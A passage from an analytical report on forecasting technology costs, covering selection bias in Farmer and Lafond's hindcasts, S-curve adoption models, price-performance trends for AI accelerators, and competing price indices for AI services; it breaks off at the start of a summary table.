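Farmer and Lafond kept a technology only if its cost had fallen significantly over its whole record, including the years that the hindcasts treat as an unknown future. A real forecaster can't apply this filter. It would tend to exclude a product whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back, along with the worst forecasts for that product. The effect on the results may be limited, because the random-walk formula doesn't require costs to fall and gives a wide forecast range when they are erratic. But the hindcasts can't show whether it is, because they leave out all 13 rejected series,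 including nuclear electricity.

Coal power shows that a cost trend can reverse after decades. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The construction cost per kilowatt of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the rise. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from almost seventy years of decline would have been wrong almost immediately.

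Improvement can also stop. The earliest coal plants turned less than 3% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years and then stayed at 32% to 34% for half a century. Once efficiency stopped rising, the fuel cost of electricity depended mainly on the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that the price of coal sets a fluctuating minimum for the cost of coal power, however cheap the plants become.

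The 66 series include neither coal nor coal plants. The model doesn't represent breaks in trend, but the hindcast errors do reflect those that occurred within the collection. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. That conclusion is fair for the technologies they tested, which they had selected for continued improvement.

They acknowledge that dropping every series with a questionable unit would have left them little data. They argue that better units would only make the forecasts more accurate, so their results are a lower bound on the accuracy possible. This argument is persuasive where the errors in the data are random, but less so where quality improves steadily, as it did for televisions, because the errors then all run in the same direction.

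Computing has improved at an accelerating rate over very long spans, so a forecast that assumes a constant rate would be too pessimistic. The long-range hindcasts, by contrast, were too optimistic. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would be significantly less accurate than Wright's law over longer horizons than they could test.

### Statistical models against experts

The value of the statistical method depends partly on how it compares with the usual alternative, asking experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) checks both kinds of forecast for energy technologies against the costs that followed. The models did better overall, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

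The width of the ranges may explain part of the difference. Using solar module prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that costs would keep falling by about 10% a year, but they gave a probability of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow by comparison, although another set of expert estimates broadly matched the model.

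Trend extrapolation has done less well on quantities other than cost. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy production, without giving an error range, and projected that solar would supply 20% of the energy the world consumes by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which photovoltaics would supply 16% of electricity in 2050.

Both now look wrong, one too high and the other too low. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis that Farmer and Lafond co-supervised, Wagenvoort (2026) puts solar output in 2024 at 1.9 petawatt-hours. That is about 6% of the world's electricity and 2% to 3% of its useful energy. If output keeps growing by about 30% a year, solar will supply around 5% of useful energy in 2027, a quarter of what the trend implied. At the same rate, it would pass 16% of electricity before 2030. Farmer and Lafond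 had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential.

### Forecasting adoption with S-curves

Production and adoption can't grow exponentially for long because markets fill up. Wagenvoort and colleagues therefore used a curve whose growth rate shrinks as it nears a ceiling. If Y is the present level, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate, the growth rate at any moment is:

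k × [1 − (Y/L)^β]

When β equals 1, this is the logistic curve, the most familiar S-curve, and growth at the halfway point is half its initial rate. The best overall value in the data was about 2/3, at which growth has already dropped to 37% of its initial rate by the halfway point. With the 120 technologies rescaled to a common starting rate, timing and ceiling, this one curve accounted for 93% of the variation, though the fits were made with hindsight.

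Wagenvoort and colleagues made each forecast as if the technology had just reached 5% of its ceiling. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough earlier data for this. The median error was a factor of two, so half the errors were larger, but some forecasts reached up to 100 years ahead. The logistic curve did worse than their method at every horizon. The Gompertz curve, another common choice, did slightly better at short horizons but was systematically too low at longer ones. The ranges around the forecasts were somewhat too narrow, so the researchers widened them by an amount calibrated on the same technologies.

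This study selected technologies more strictly than the cost studies did. From 1,362 series, it kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, which excludes failures and most newer products. It also took β and the correlation between shocks from the complete histories. A technology's position on its curve is clear only in retrospect, so a forecaster at the time could not have known that a technology was at the 5% point.

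Wagenvoort's thesis examines this last problem by fitting S-curves to simulated data in the standard way. The estimated ceiling tended to be too low, and the bias could persist even after 30% of the curve was visible. The forecasting method reduces the problem by starting from the growth rates and volatilities of the other technologies and adjusting them as data arrive, but the ceiling is still very uncertain when only early data are available. Solar's growth is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the thesis's forecast of its supply in 2050 ranges from 13 to 470 PWh, with a median of about 80. The working paper gives a range of 18 to 290 PWh, with a median of about 85. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and its range is only 4 to 17 PWh.

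A test from outside the Oxford group was less favourable to S-curves. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) used an online archive of more than two million research papers to forecast the number of papers in technical fields. For most fields, S-curves were about as accurate as a simple time-series model from the ARIMA family, which includes the random walk with drift. For a few emerging fields, the S-curve errors were about a hundred times larger than usual. Glavackij and colleagues recommend the simple model over the S-curve, though their own neural network did better than both, with errors 13.5% lower on average than those of the next best method.

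Paper counts measure research activity, not adoption, and Glavackij and colleagues used a different curve and different statistical safeguards from the Oxford group. Still, the large errors came in young fields, as one would expect. An S-curve forecast needs an estimate of the ceiling, and a young field's record contains almost no information about it.

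## Price records of AI chips

Farmer and Lafond's collection included transistors, memory chips and hard disks, so their method should transfer more easily to AI chips than to anything else in AI. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells most GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. The industry calls all of these chips accelerators. Published estimates of how fast computation on accelerators gets cheaper range from about 23% to 41% a year, and much of the disagreement is over what counts as a unit of computation.

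### The newest estimate and the older ones

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total computing power of the accelerators sold by what buyers spent on them. The data cover 24 kinds of chip. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). The cost of computation therefore fell by about 33% a year, a drift of −0.40. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives 49% as the current trend.

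The confidence interval covers the slope of a line fitted to past data, so it is not a forecast range. Growth was also very uneven, with performance per dollar rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Individual chips got only slightly cheaper. Epoch AI's price for the H100, the main chip of the previous generation, falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from buyers switching to newer chips, and the three years of data include only one large switch.

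Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. This record has only two yearly changes, while the shortest records that Farmer and Lafond tested had four. Their method estimates drift from only the first and last values, which gives about 40% growth a year on the same quarterly data, compared with 49% from the fitted line. The volatility looks normal for a technology that improves this fast. The two yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.31 in logarithms, and Farmer and Lafond's two fits predict 0.26 and 0.32.

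Longer records exist for GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects specifications for 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025, with launch prices for about two-thirds of them. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a price trend to Epoch AI's hardware data to work out when generating an AI image again becomes cheaper than storing it.

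Several earlier estimates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the doubling time at 2.1 years for accelerators used in AI research, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Rahman (2024) estimated that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. Some sources report the gain in performance per dollar and others the fall in cost, so the table gives both.

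| Estimate | Chips and period | Unit | Yearly gain per dollar | Yearly fall in cost | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 33% | 25% | −0.28 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 accelerators, up to 2023 | 32-bit operations | 39% | 28% | −0.33 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit operations | 31% | 24% | −0.27 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations | 41% | 29% | −0.34 |
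| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit operations | 43% | 30% | −0.36 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | Operations in each chip's shortest format | 69% | 41% | −0.53 |
| Epoch AI, newest | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 49% | 33% | −0.40 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust for inflation. The adjustment matters less than the choice of unit: without it, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%.

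### Number formats

A chip stores each number as a string of bits. Scientific computing often needs 32 or 64 bits per number, but AI models tolerate rounding, so developers have moved to formats with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and less space on the chip. Epoch AI found that, compared with 32-bit numbers, accelerators did on average about 8 times as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 13 times as many with 8-bit and 18 times as many with 4-bit. Halving the number of bits would by itself only about double the speed. Much of the additional gain comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

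A price series that switches to shorter number formats as they become available doesn't have a constant unit. The best-known example is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to a 2024 version, computing speed rose a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this figure compares 16-bit operations on a 2016 chip with 4-bit operations on a 2024 chip, and that it includes a shortcut that works only when at least half the numbers are zero. The 2016 chip did 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Zheng and colleagues give 2,250 trillion for the 2024 chip without the shortcut, so the gain in 16-bit speed was about 118-fold.

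Gains from shorter number formats also have to end. Only two halvings separate 4 bits from 1, and if each doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, or about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year. The 41% yearly fall in cost that Zheng and colleagues found depends partly on these gains, and they sensibly used their 16-bit trend to project future costs.

Fixing the format at 16 bits removes only part of the problem. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for those chips. The arrival of 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores raised speeds about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain adds 0.13 to the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of operations per dollar, out of a total of 0.34, although higher chip prices offset some of it. In earlier work, Epoch AI analysed tensor cores separately and found a 30%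 yearly gain per dollar for 16-bit operations, compared with the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because tensor cores and ordinary circuits compete for the same space on a chip. A single series describes the past well, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that designers will find another improvement as valuable as tensor cores.

Epoch AI's newest series uses bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same score in both, so switching formats no longer looks like progress. The correction isn't exact, because some chips gain more speed than this from shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score is 56% higher in the shorter format. Bit-operations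 also don't count the savings for customers whose models work equally well with shorter numbers, but they are still the best unit here for a forecast.

In this unit, the long-run rate is close to the recent one. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. The comparison somewhat overstates the trend because the P100 was the last such chip before Nvidia added tensor cores.

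### Memory, electricity and working life

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by about 8% a year and memory capacity per dollar by about 9%. At 8% a year, the cost of bandwidth takes nine years to halve, compared with two years for the cost of 16-bit arithmetic.

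As with wind power, the part that improves slowly eventually makes up most of the cost. If half of a $100 computing bill is for arithmetic, which gets 29% cheaper a year, and half is for bandwidth, which gets 7% cheaper, the bill falls by 18% in the first year. After ten years it would be about $25, whereas extending the first-year rate would give $14. Shorter number formats help somewhat, since the same bandwidth carries twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers.

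The purchase price of a chip is also only part of the cost of using it. For the hardware alone:

cost per operation = purchase price / (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × working life)

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that developers achieve 35% of peak speed and replace chips after two years. If they kept the chips for four years, the hardware cost per operation would halve with no change in the purchase price. The trend in purchase prices therefore matches the trend in hardware cost per operation only while utilisation and working life stay about the same.

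Electricity has not slowed the decline in the cost of computation so far. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the energy needed for a 16-bit operation fell by about 31% a year, slightly faster than the price of the operation. But the decline in energy per operation has slowed, from about 45% a year between the P100 in 2016 and the A100 in 2020 to about 23% a year between the A100 and the B200 in 2024.

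Rental prices cover the cost of hardware, electricity and maintenance, plus the cloud provider's profit. They can fall because chips have improved or because providers have spare capacity, and they can rise when demand exceeds supply. For chips that were only available to rent, Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study assumed that 40% of the rental price was profit. Adding such figures to a series of purchase prices would be misleading, because any change in the true margin would look like technical progress or the lack of it.

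### Margins and shortages

Purchase prices include a margin too. Epoch AI says Nvidia's margin is relatively high but gives no figure in its analysis. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI priced the Google chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the Nvidia chip at what customers pay Nvidia. Nvidia's margin therefore accounts for some of the gap, but the data aren't enough to calculate how much.

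This affects the trend as well as the comparison. If more spending moved from Nvidia to chips that cloud companies design for themselves, average performance per dollar would jump even if no chip became cheaper to make. Competition that forced Nvidia to cut its margin would have a similar effect. These one-time gains would distort the estimated drift just as a change of unit would.

Shortages push prices up. Epoch AI reported in 2023 that the price of a given GPU had typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 since 2019. That is a change of 0.41 in natural logarithms, or a full year of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI's newest price series can't show how the 2026 memory shortage has affected accelerators, because it ends in 2025 and uses a single price for every chip except the H100 and H200. Shocks are permanent in the random walk model, so a forecast that starts from shortage prices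 will be too high if the shortage ends.

### How steady the trend has been

The price of AI computation has fallen with a drift between −0.27 and −0.40, measured in a fixed format or in bit-operations. That is slower than the declines for memory chips, transistors and hard disks in Farmer and Lafond's data, the slowest of which had a drift of −0.45. The units differ, since the price of a transistor is not the price of a calculation, but the slower decline is consistent with older evidence of a slowdown. Grace (2017) found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years for a couple of decades, a drift of −0.58, and then slowed to a tenfold fall in about twelve years, a drift of −0.19. She described the underlying data as a mess. If her figures are roughly right, the decline has since sped up again, but not to its earlier rate.

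Hard disks are a harder test, because their prices began falling more slowly after the period that Farmer and Lafond studied. Zheng and colleagues cite a survey in which consumer disks cost $46 per terabyte in 2010 and $14.40 in 2022, a 3.2-fold fall, or about 9% a year. Farmer and Lafond's drift for disks was equivalent to a fall of 44% a year, which would have cut the price about a thousandfold over twelve years.

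Disk prices fell by less than even Farmer and Lafond's 95% range would have allowed. With their volatility of 0.32, 20 yearly prices and full correction for correlated shocks, the smallest fall within that range would have been about 17-fold. If prices fell evenly after 2010, they would have left the range after about four years. The survey may not cover the same disks as Farmer and Lafond's series, but that is unlikely to explain such a large miss. A 95% range should fail occasionally, and this is only one technology, but it is one of the few in the collection that improved as fast as AI chips.

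The decline in magnetic tape prices slowed more gradually. Zheng and colleagues' prices for successive generations of tape imply that the price per terabyte fell by about 24% a year from 2013 to 2017, 8% a year from 2017 to 2021, and 2% a year from 2021 to 2025.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

A steady rate of improvement can hide a growing effort to maintain it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in 2020 how many researchers it takes to keep up Moore's law. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), they found that doubling the power of a processor now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Below the Surface* adds that physical limits and rising costs both contribute and are hard to separate. For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate from the same economists that the effective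 number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while progress continued at a roughly constant rate.

Half a century contains 25 doublings at two years each. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that time, so each doubling needed about 12% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers stopped growing, and a given doubling took the same total work however many researchers shared it, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last. The next two would take 4.8 years instead of four, and the next four would take nearly eleven years instead of eight.

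Progress would slow gradually, so a forecast would be only slightly too optimistic for the next few years, but the error would grow over longer periods. Forecasts based on Wright's law carry a similar risk, since chip production can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. Effort could also grow faster than before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI systems able to do research could more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Farmer and Lafond's model has no term for effort, so its forecasts assume that whatever growth in effort sustained the past trend will continue.

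### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

The inflation-adjusted purchase price of peak computing power in data-centre accelerators, measured in bit-operations or in a fixed 16-bit format, meets the five conditions better than any other hardware quantity. Epoch AI's three years of sales data are the best guide to current prices, but the drift and volatility should be estimated from records as long as the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues covered. The price of bandwidth needs a separate forecast. Its drift of about −0.08 is typical of the slowly improving technologies that make up most of Farmer and Lafond's collection, so the hindcasts are a better guide to the price of bandwidth than to the price of arithmetic.

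About five years is a reasonable limit for the arithmetic forecast. A constant research workforce would make little difference over that time, but the disk forecast would have failed at about that point. The choice of series matters even within five years. A drift of −0.27 implies that the price of a given amount of computing power will fall about fourfold, and a drift of −0.40 implies about sevenfold. Over ten years, the falls are 15-fold and 55-fold.

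## Price records of AI services

The price of chips is only one part of what customers pay for AI. A service can also get cheaper because a smaller model can now do the work of a larger one, or because the seller accepts a thinner margin. Most published estimates therefore show AI prices falling much faster than the 24% to 33% a year found for chips. The estimates range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, a rate that would cut a $100 charge to 11 cents in one year.

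These figures come mostly from the same kind of public price lists. The main disagreement is over how to hold quality constant when the models on sale keep changing.

### The cheapest model above a score

The most common way to track AI prices is to fix a benchmark score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Ben Cottier and colleagues used this method in a 2025 study published by Epoch AI. They measured how fast the price per million tokens fell for models that reached chosen scores on six benchmarks, using data from April 2023 to March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the chosen scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

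Part of that spread comes from turning short records into yearly rates. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By the end of July, its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the same overall score, cost $0.20 and $1.20. This 12.5-fold fall in about four months compounds to nearly 2,000-fold over a year, but if nothing cheaper appeared in the next eight months, the fall for the year would be 12.5-fold. Cottier and colleagues found that the fastest declines were also the most recent, and cautioned that these might not last.

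### The cost of running a whole benchmark

The cost of an answer depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Customers also pay for the tokens in a reasoning model's intermediate steps, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used on the test by the lowest price on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs.

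For each benchmark they fitted this regression:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln[Y/(1−Y)]. It stretches the scale near the top and bottom, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the drift in cost at a constant score. The main sample contained only models on the price-performance frontier, so it excluded any model with a lower score and a higher cost than an earlier one.

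The cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The evidence is much better for science questions, with 138 prices from 93 models, than for software repairs, with 21 from 19. When the researchers also included models that were not on the frontier, the declines were almost half as large. The researchers suggest that the developers of those models were optimising for something else, such as speed.

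Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their rates are lower than Epoch AI's earlier ones. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start a year later and so exclude any effects of the market being new, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their rates still vary widely with the score. On the science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

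Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, also allowed for failed attempts. They measured the expected cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of an attempt by its probability of success. If an attempt costs 1 cent and works half the time, a correct answer costs 2 cents. This assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free. Gundlach and colleagues quote declines in this measure of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another. The choice of test can therefore matter as much as the choice of method, even within one subject.

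### The price of thought

The newest estimate of this type comes from Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report. They estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They compared different models and different settings of the same model, because customers can often set how long a reasoning model thinks. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

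*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that costs fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics. Its main example is a score of 75% on the science questions, which cost about 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna a little under 18 months later. This 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, is much faster than the average.

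The main reason may be that prices fall fastest for newly reached scores. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given level of performance falls at first by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and two years later by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it, until competitors catch up.

This pattern explains some of the spread in the earlier studies. Developers reached the highest scores most recently, so the price record for a high score is usually short and covers only the steepest part of the decline. An average rate across scores therefore depends on how many old and new scores the researcher includes. The rates for individual scores are more informative, but they violate the condition of steady drift, so someone who extrapolated from a score's first year would predict far too large a fall in its third.

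Sources differ on how long the trend has lasted. The detailed measurements begin in 2023, and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes the result as a fall over three years. Roodman and Bye give five years, because coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021. CatalystNeuro's blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task and reports a fall of about thirtyfold over the year to August 2026. A company blog post is a weaker source, but its figure is within the range for fairly new scores.

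### Comparison with past technologies

Roodman and Bye claim that no other transformative technology seems to have become cheaper so quickly. By their figures, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity. These multiples compare logarithmic rates. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that battery prices fell about 100-fold from 1991 to 2024, a drift of −0.14 a year. Eighteen times that is close to −2.56, the drift for a 13-fold fall in a year. The table converts the other multiples in the same way.

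| Technology | AI's decline as a multiple | Implied drift | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 1 | −2.56 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | −0.64 | 47% |
| Computing, up to 2001 | 6 | −0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries, 1991–2024 | 18 | −0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century up to 1973 | 54 | −0.05 | 5% |

Tom's Hardware objects that the series for computing and electricity end decades ago. The early end dates probably don't favor AI in the comparison. The price of computation fell more slowly after 2001 than before, at least for a time, so a longer series would show a slower average decline. Solar power came after the electricity series ends, but its drift of about −0.10 would not have changed the ranking either.

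A bigger problem is that the comparison sets three years of AI prices, including the steep declines in the first months after each new score, against averages over two decades or more. Farmer and Lafond's 13 yearly prices for DNA sequencing give a drift of −0.84, faster than the −0.64 implied here. With that drift, AI prices would be falling about three times as fast as sequencing prices, instead of four.

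The units also differ, since a kilowatt-hour is an input, whereas people want a correct answer for its own sake. The price of electric light fell faster than the price of electricity because bulbs also improved. Similarly, the cost of solving a fixed mathematical problem on a computer fell faster than the cost of an operation because programmers found better methods. The price of a correct AI answer reflects improvements in both hardware and software, while the computing series reflects only hardware.

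Still, these problems are too small to change the ranking if one accepts the benchmark method. Even for a score that models reached two years ago, the price falls 4.7-fold a year, a drift of −1.55, which is nearly twice Farmer and Lafond's figure for DNA sequencing. But the ranking depends on the method, and the one economists use to measure prices when quality changes gives a much slower decline.

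### One set of prices, several rates

To measure how fast a whole market is getting cheaper, a statistical agency usually builds a price index, because following only the cheapest product isn't enough. A matched-model index tracks the price of each existing product and leaves out a new product until its second period on sale. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate the price change at constant quality, so it can include a new product as soon as it goes on sale.

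An invented market with three AI models shows how much the methods' results can differ. At the start of the year, only models A and B are on sale. A has a capability of 1 and costs $1 per million tokens, while B has a capability of 2 and costs $16. A year later, their prices have not changed, but model C is also on sale, with a capability of 3 and a price of $4. B uses 1,000 tokens to answer a typical question, and C uses 2,000 because it reasons at greater length.

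| Method | Price at the start | Price a year later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | A $1, B $16 | A $1, B $16 | No change |
| Cheapest model at least as good as A, per token | $1 (A) | $1 (A) | No change |
| Cheapest model at least as good as B, per token | $16 (B) | $4 (C) | 4-fold fall |
| Cheapest model at least as good as B, per question | 1.6 cents (B) | 0.8 cents (C) | 2-fold fall |
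| Hedonic index, per token | Regression on A and B | Regression on A, B and C | 1.7-fold fall |

The hedonic result takes a little more work. The regression is:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ

Here δ is the change between the two dates at constant capability. Fitting it to the five prices gives a β of 1.11, so each additional unit of capability makes a model about three times as expensive. The average log price of the models on sale is the same at both dates, because C's price is exactly in the middle on a logarithmic scale. But their average capability rises from 1.5 to 2, so the index changes by 0 − 1.11 × 0.5 = −0.55, a fall of 43%.

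All these results are arithmetically correct. A customer who needs B's level of ability and pays by the token saves three-quarters of the bill, while a customer who only needs A saves nothing.

### A price index for AI services

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that something very like this happened in the real market. Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly using archived web pages. The prices are for text and code services that other software can call directly. Zhu combined input and output prices in a weighted average, giving input three times the weight of output.

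Between January 2025 and July 2026, his matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or 7%. The hedonic index he had specified in advance fell by 0.51 a year, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. The hedonic index fell entirely because better models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

The hedonic index moved in steps, with half of the total change occurring in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. In the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale contributed at most 0.002 to the change in the log index. A matched-model index misses these steps because it compares only models sold in both periods. Zhu points to a precedent in microprocessors, where the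 official US index understated the price decline once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

An unweighted index also does not account for how much each model is used. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026 (Willison 2026). In an unweighted matched-model index of about 300 listings, such a cut to one listing lowers the index by only half a percent. Zhu had no usage data for the full period, but weighting by usage for 56 models in 2025 raised the hedonic price decline from 1.94 to 3.07 a year in logarithms. This sample is too small to correct the main result, but it suggests that prices fell faster for the models people used most.

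The fall also seems to have paused. The index dropped by 0.81 over the eleven months from February to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 over the next seven, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At the central 2025 pace, it would have dropped by about 0.52 in those seven months, which is well outside the interval. However, the 2025 pace is uncertain enough that the slow end of its range is compatible with the 2026 figures. The price cut to Luna also came at the very end of the window.

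The August version of Zhu's paper reported a faster decline, 0.73 a year up to August 2026. Zhu still reports that figure as an alternative, but his main result now ends in July because he had taken August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archives. That change of source altered almost all the listings between July and August, while the median price change was zero for the 203 models he could price in both months. Starting the window one month later, which leaves out the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu concludes that a rate from such a short and uneven record does not support any forecast.

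List prices may also differ from what customers pay. According to figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, the effective price its customers paid fell by 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic in the weeks after 1 August (Fortune, 2026). The fall could be due to discounts, price cuts or customers moving to cheaper models. If discounts have grown over time, list prices understate the decline in what customers pay.

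### How suspect benchmarks change the rate

To run the regression, Zhu needed a single capability number for each model. No benchmark covers every model, so he estimated the numbers from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks with a method from educational testing:

logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models serve as anchors that put the generations on a common scale, much as a few shared questions allow examiners to compare pupils who sat different exams.

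If developers train a model on a benchmark's questions, it will score higher on that benchmark than its general ability would predict. Zhu checked for this by testing whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years scored differently on a benchmark. He could test nine of the ten anchors and found such differences in six. Leaked questions could explain these differences, but so could other ways in which models from different years differ.

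Removing the six hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two scales was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the index fell by 0.38 a year instead of 0.89.

The invented market shows how this can happen. Suppose that, without the suspect benchmarks, B's capability is 1.5 instead of 2, while A and C stay at 1 and 3. The ranking is still A, B, C. In the regression, one unit of capability raises the log price by 0.60, down from 1.11. The average capability of the models on sale rises by 0.58, slightly more than before. The index therefore falls by 0.35 in log terms, or 30%, instead of 43%, though no price has changed. Zhu's data followed the same pattern, with the value of a unit of capability falling from 1.00 to 0.48 while the improvement in capability barely changed.

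A hedonic index therefore requires a measure of how much better one model is than another, which rankings don't provide. The cheapest-model method requires only the order. In the example, C is still at least as good as B, so the fourfold fall stands. But that method is less reliable if developers train their cheap new models on the benchmark that sets the threshold. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman call this practice "benchmark-maxxing" and argue that it can't explain their whole result. That seems right given that they found a 13-fold yearly fall, but the practice could still make their estimated rate of decline too high.

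Zhu's estimate of the price decline also depends on how he handles error in the capability estimates. His pre-specified method draws a range of plausible values for each model, which he says makes the link between price and capability look too weak. It gives the slowest decline of his three treatments when all ten anchors are included. Without the six suspect anchors, the three treatments give declines of between 0.34 and 0.38 a year, and two of the three intervals include zero. His results are therefore best summarized as a fall of between 0.34 and 0.89 a year, with more uncertainty beyond that range.

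### The estimates side by side

The table puts the estimates in common units. It includes an OECD index that Zhu used for comparison. That index covers image and audio models as well as text models.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year, as a factor | Fall per year | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
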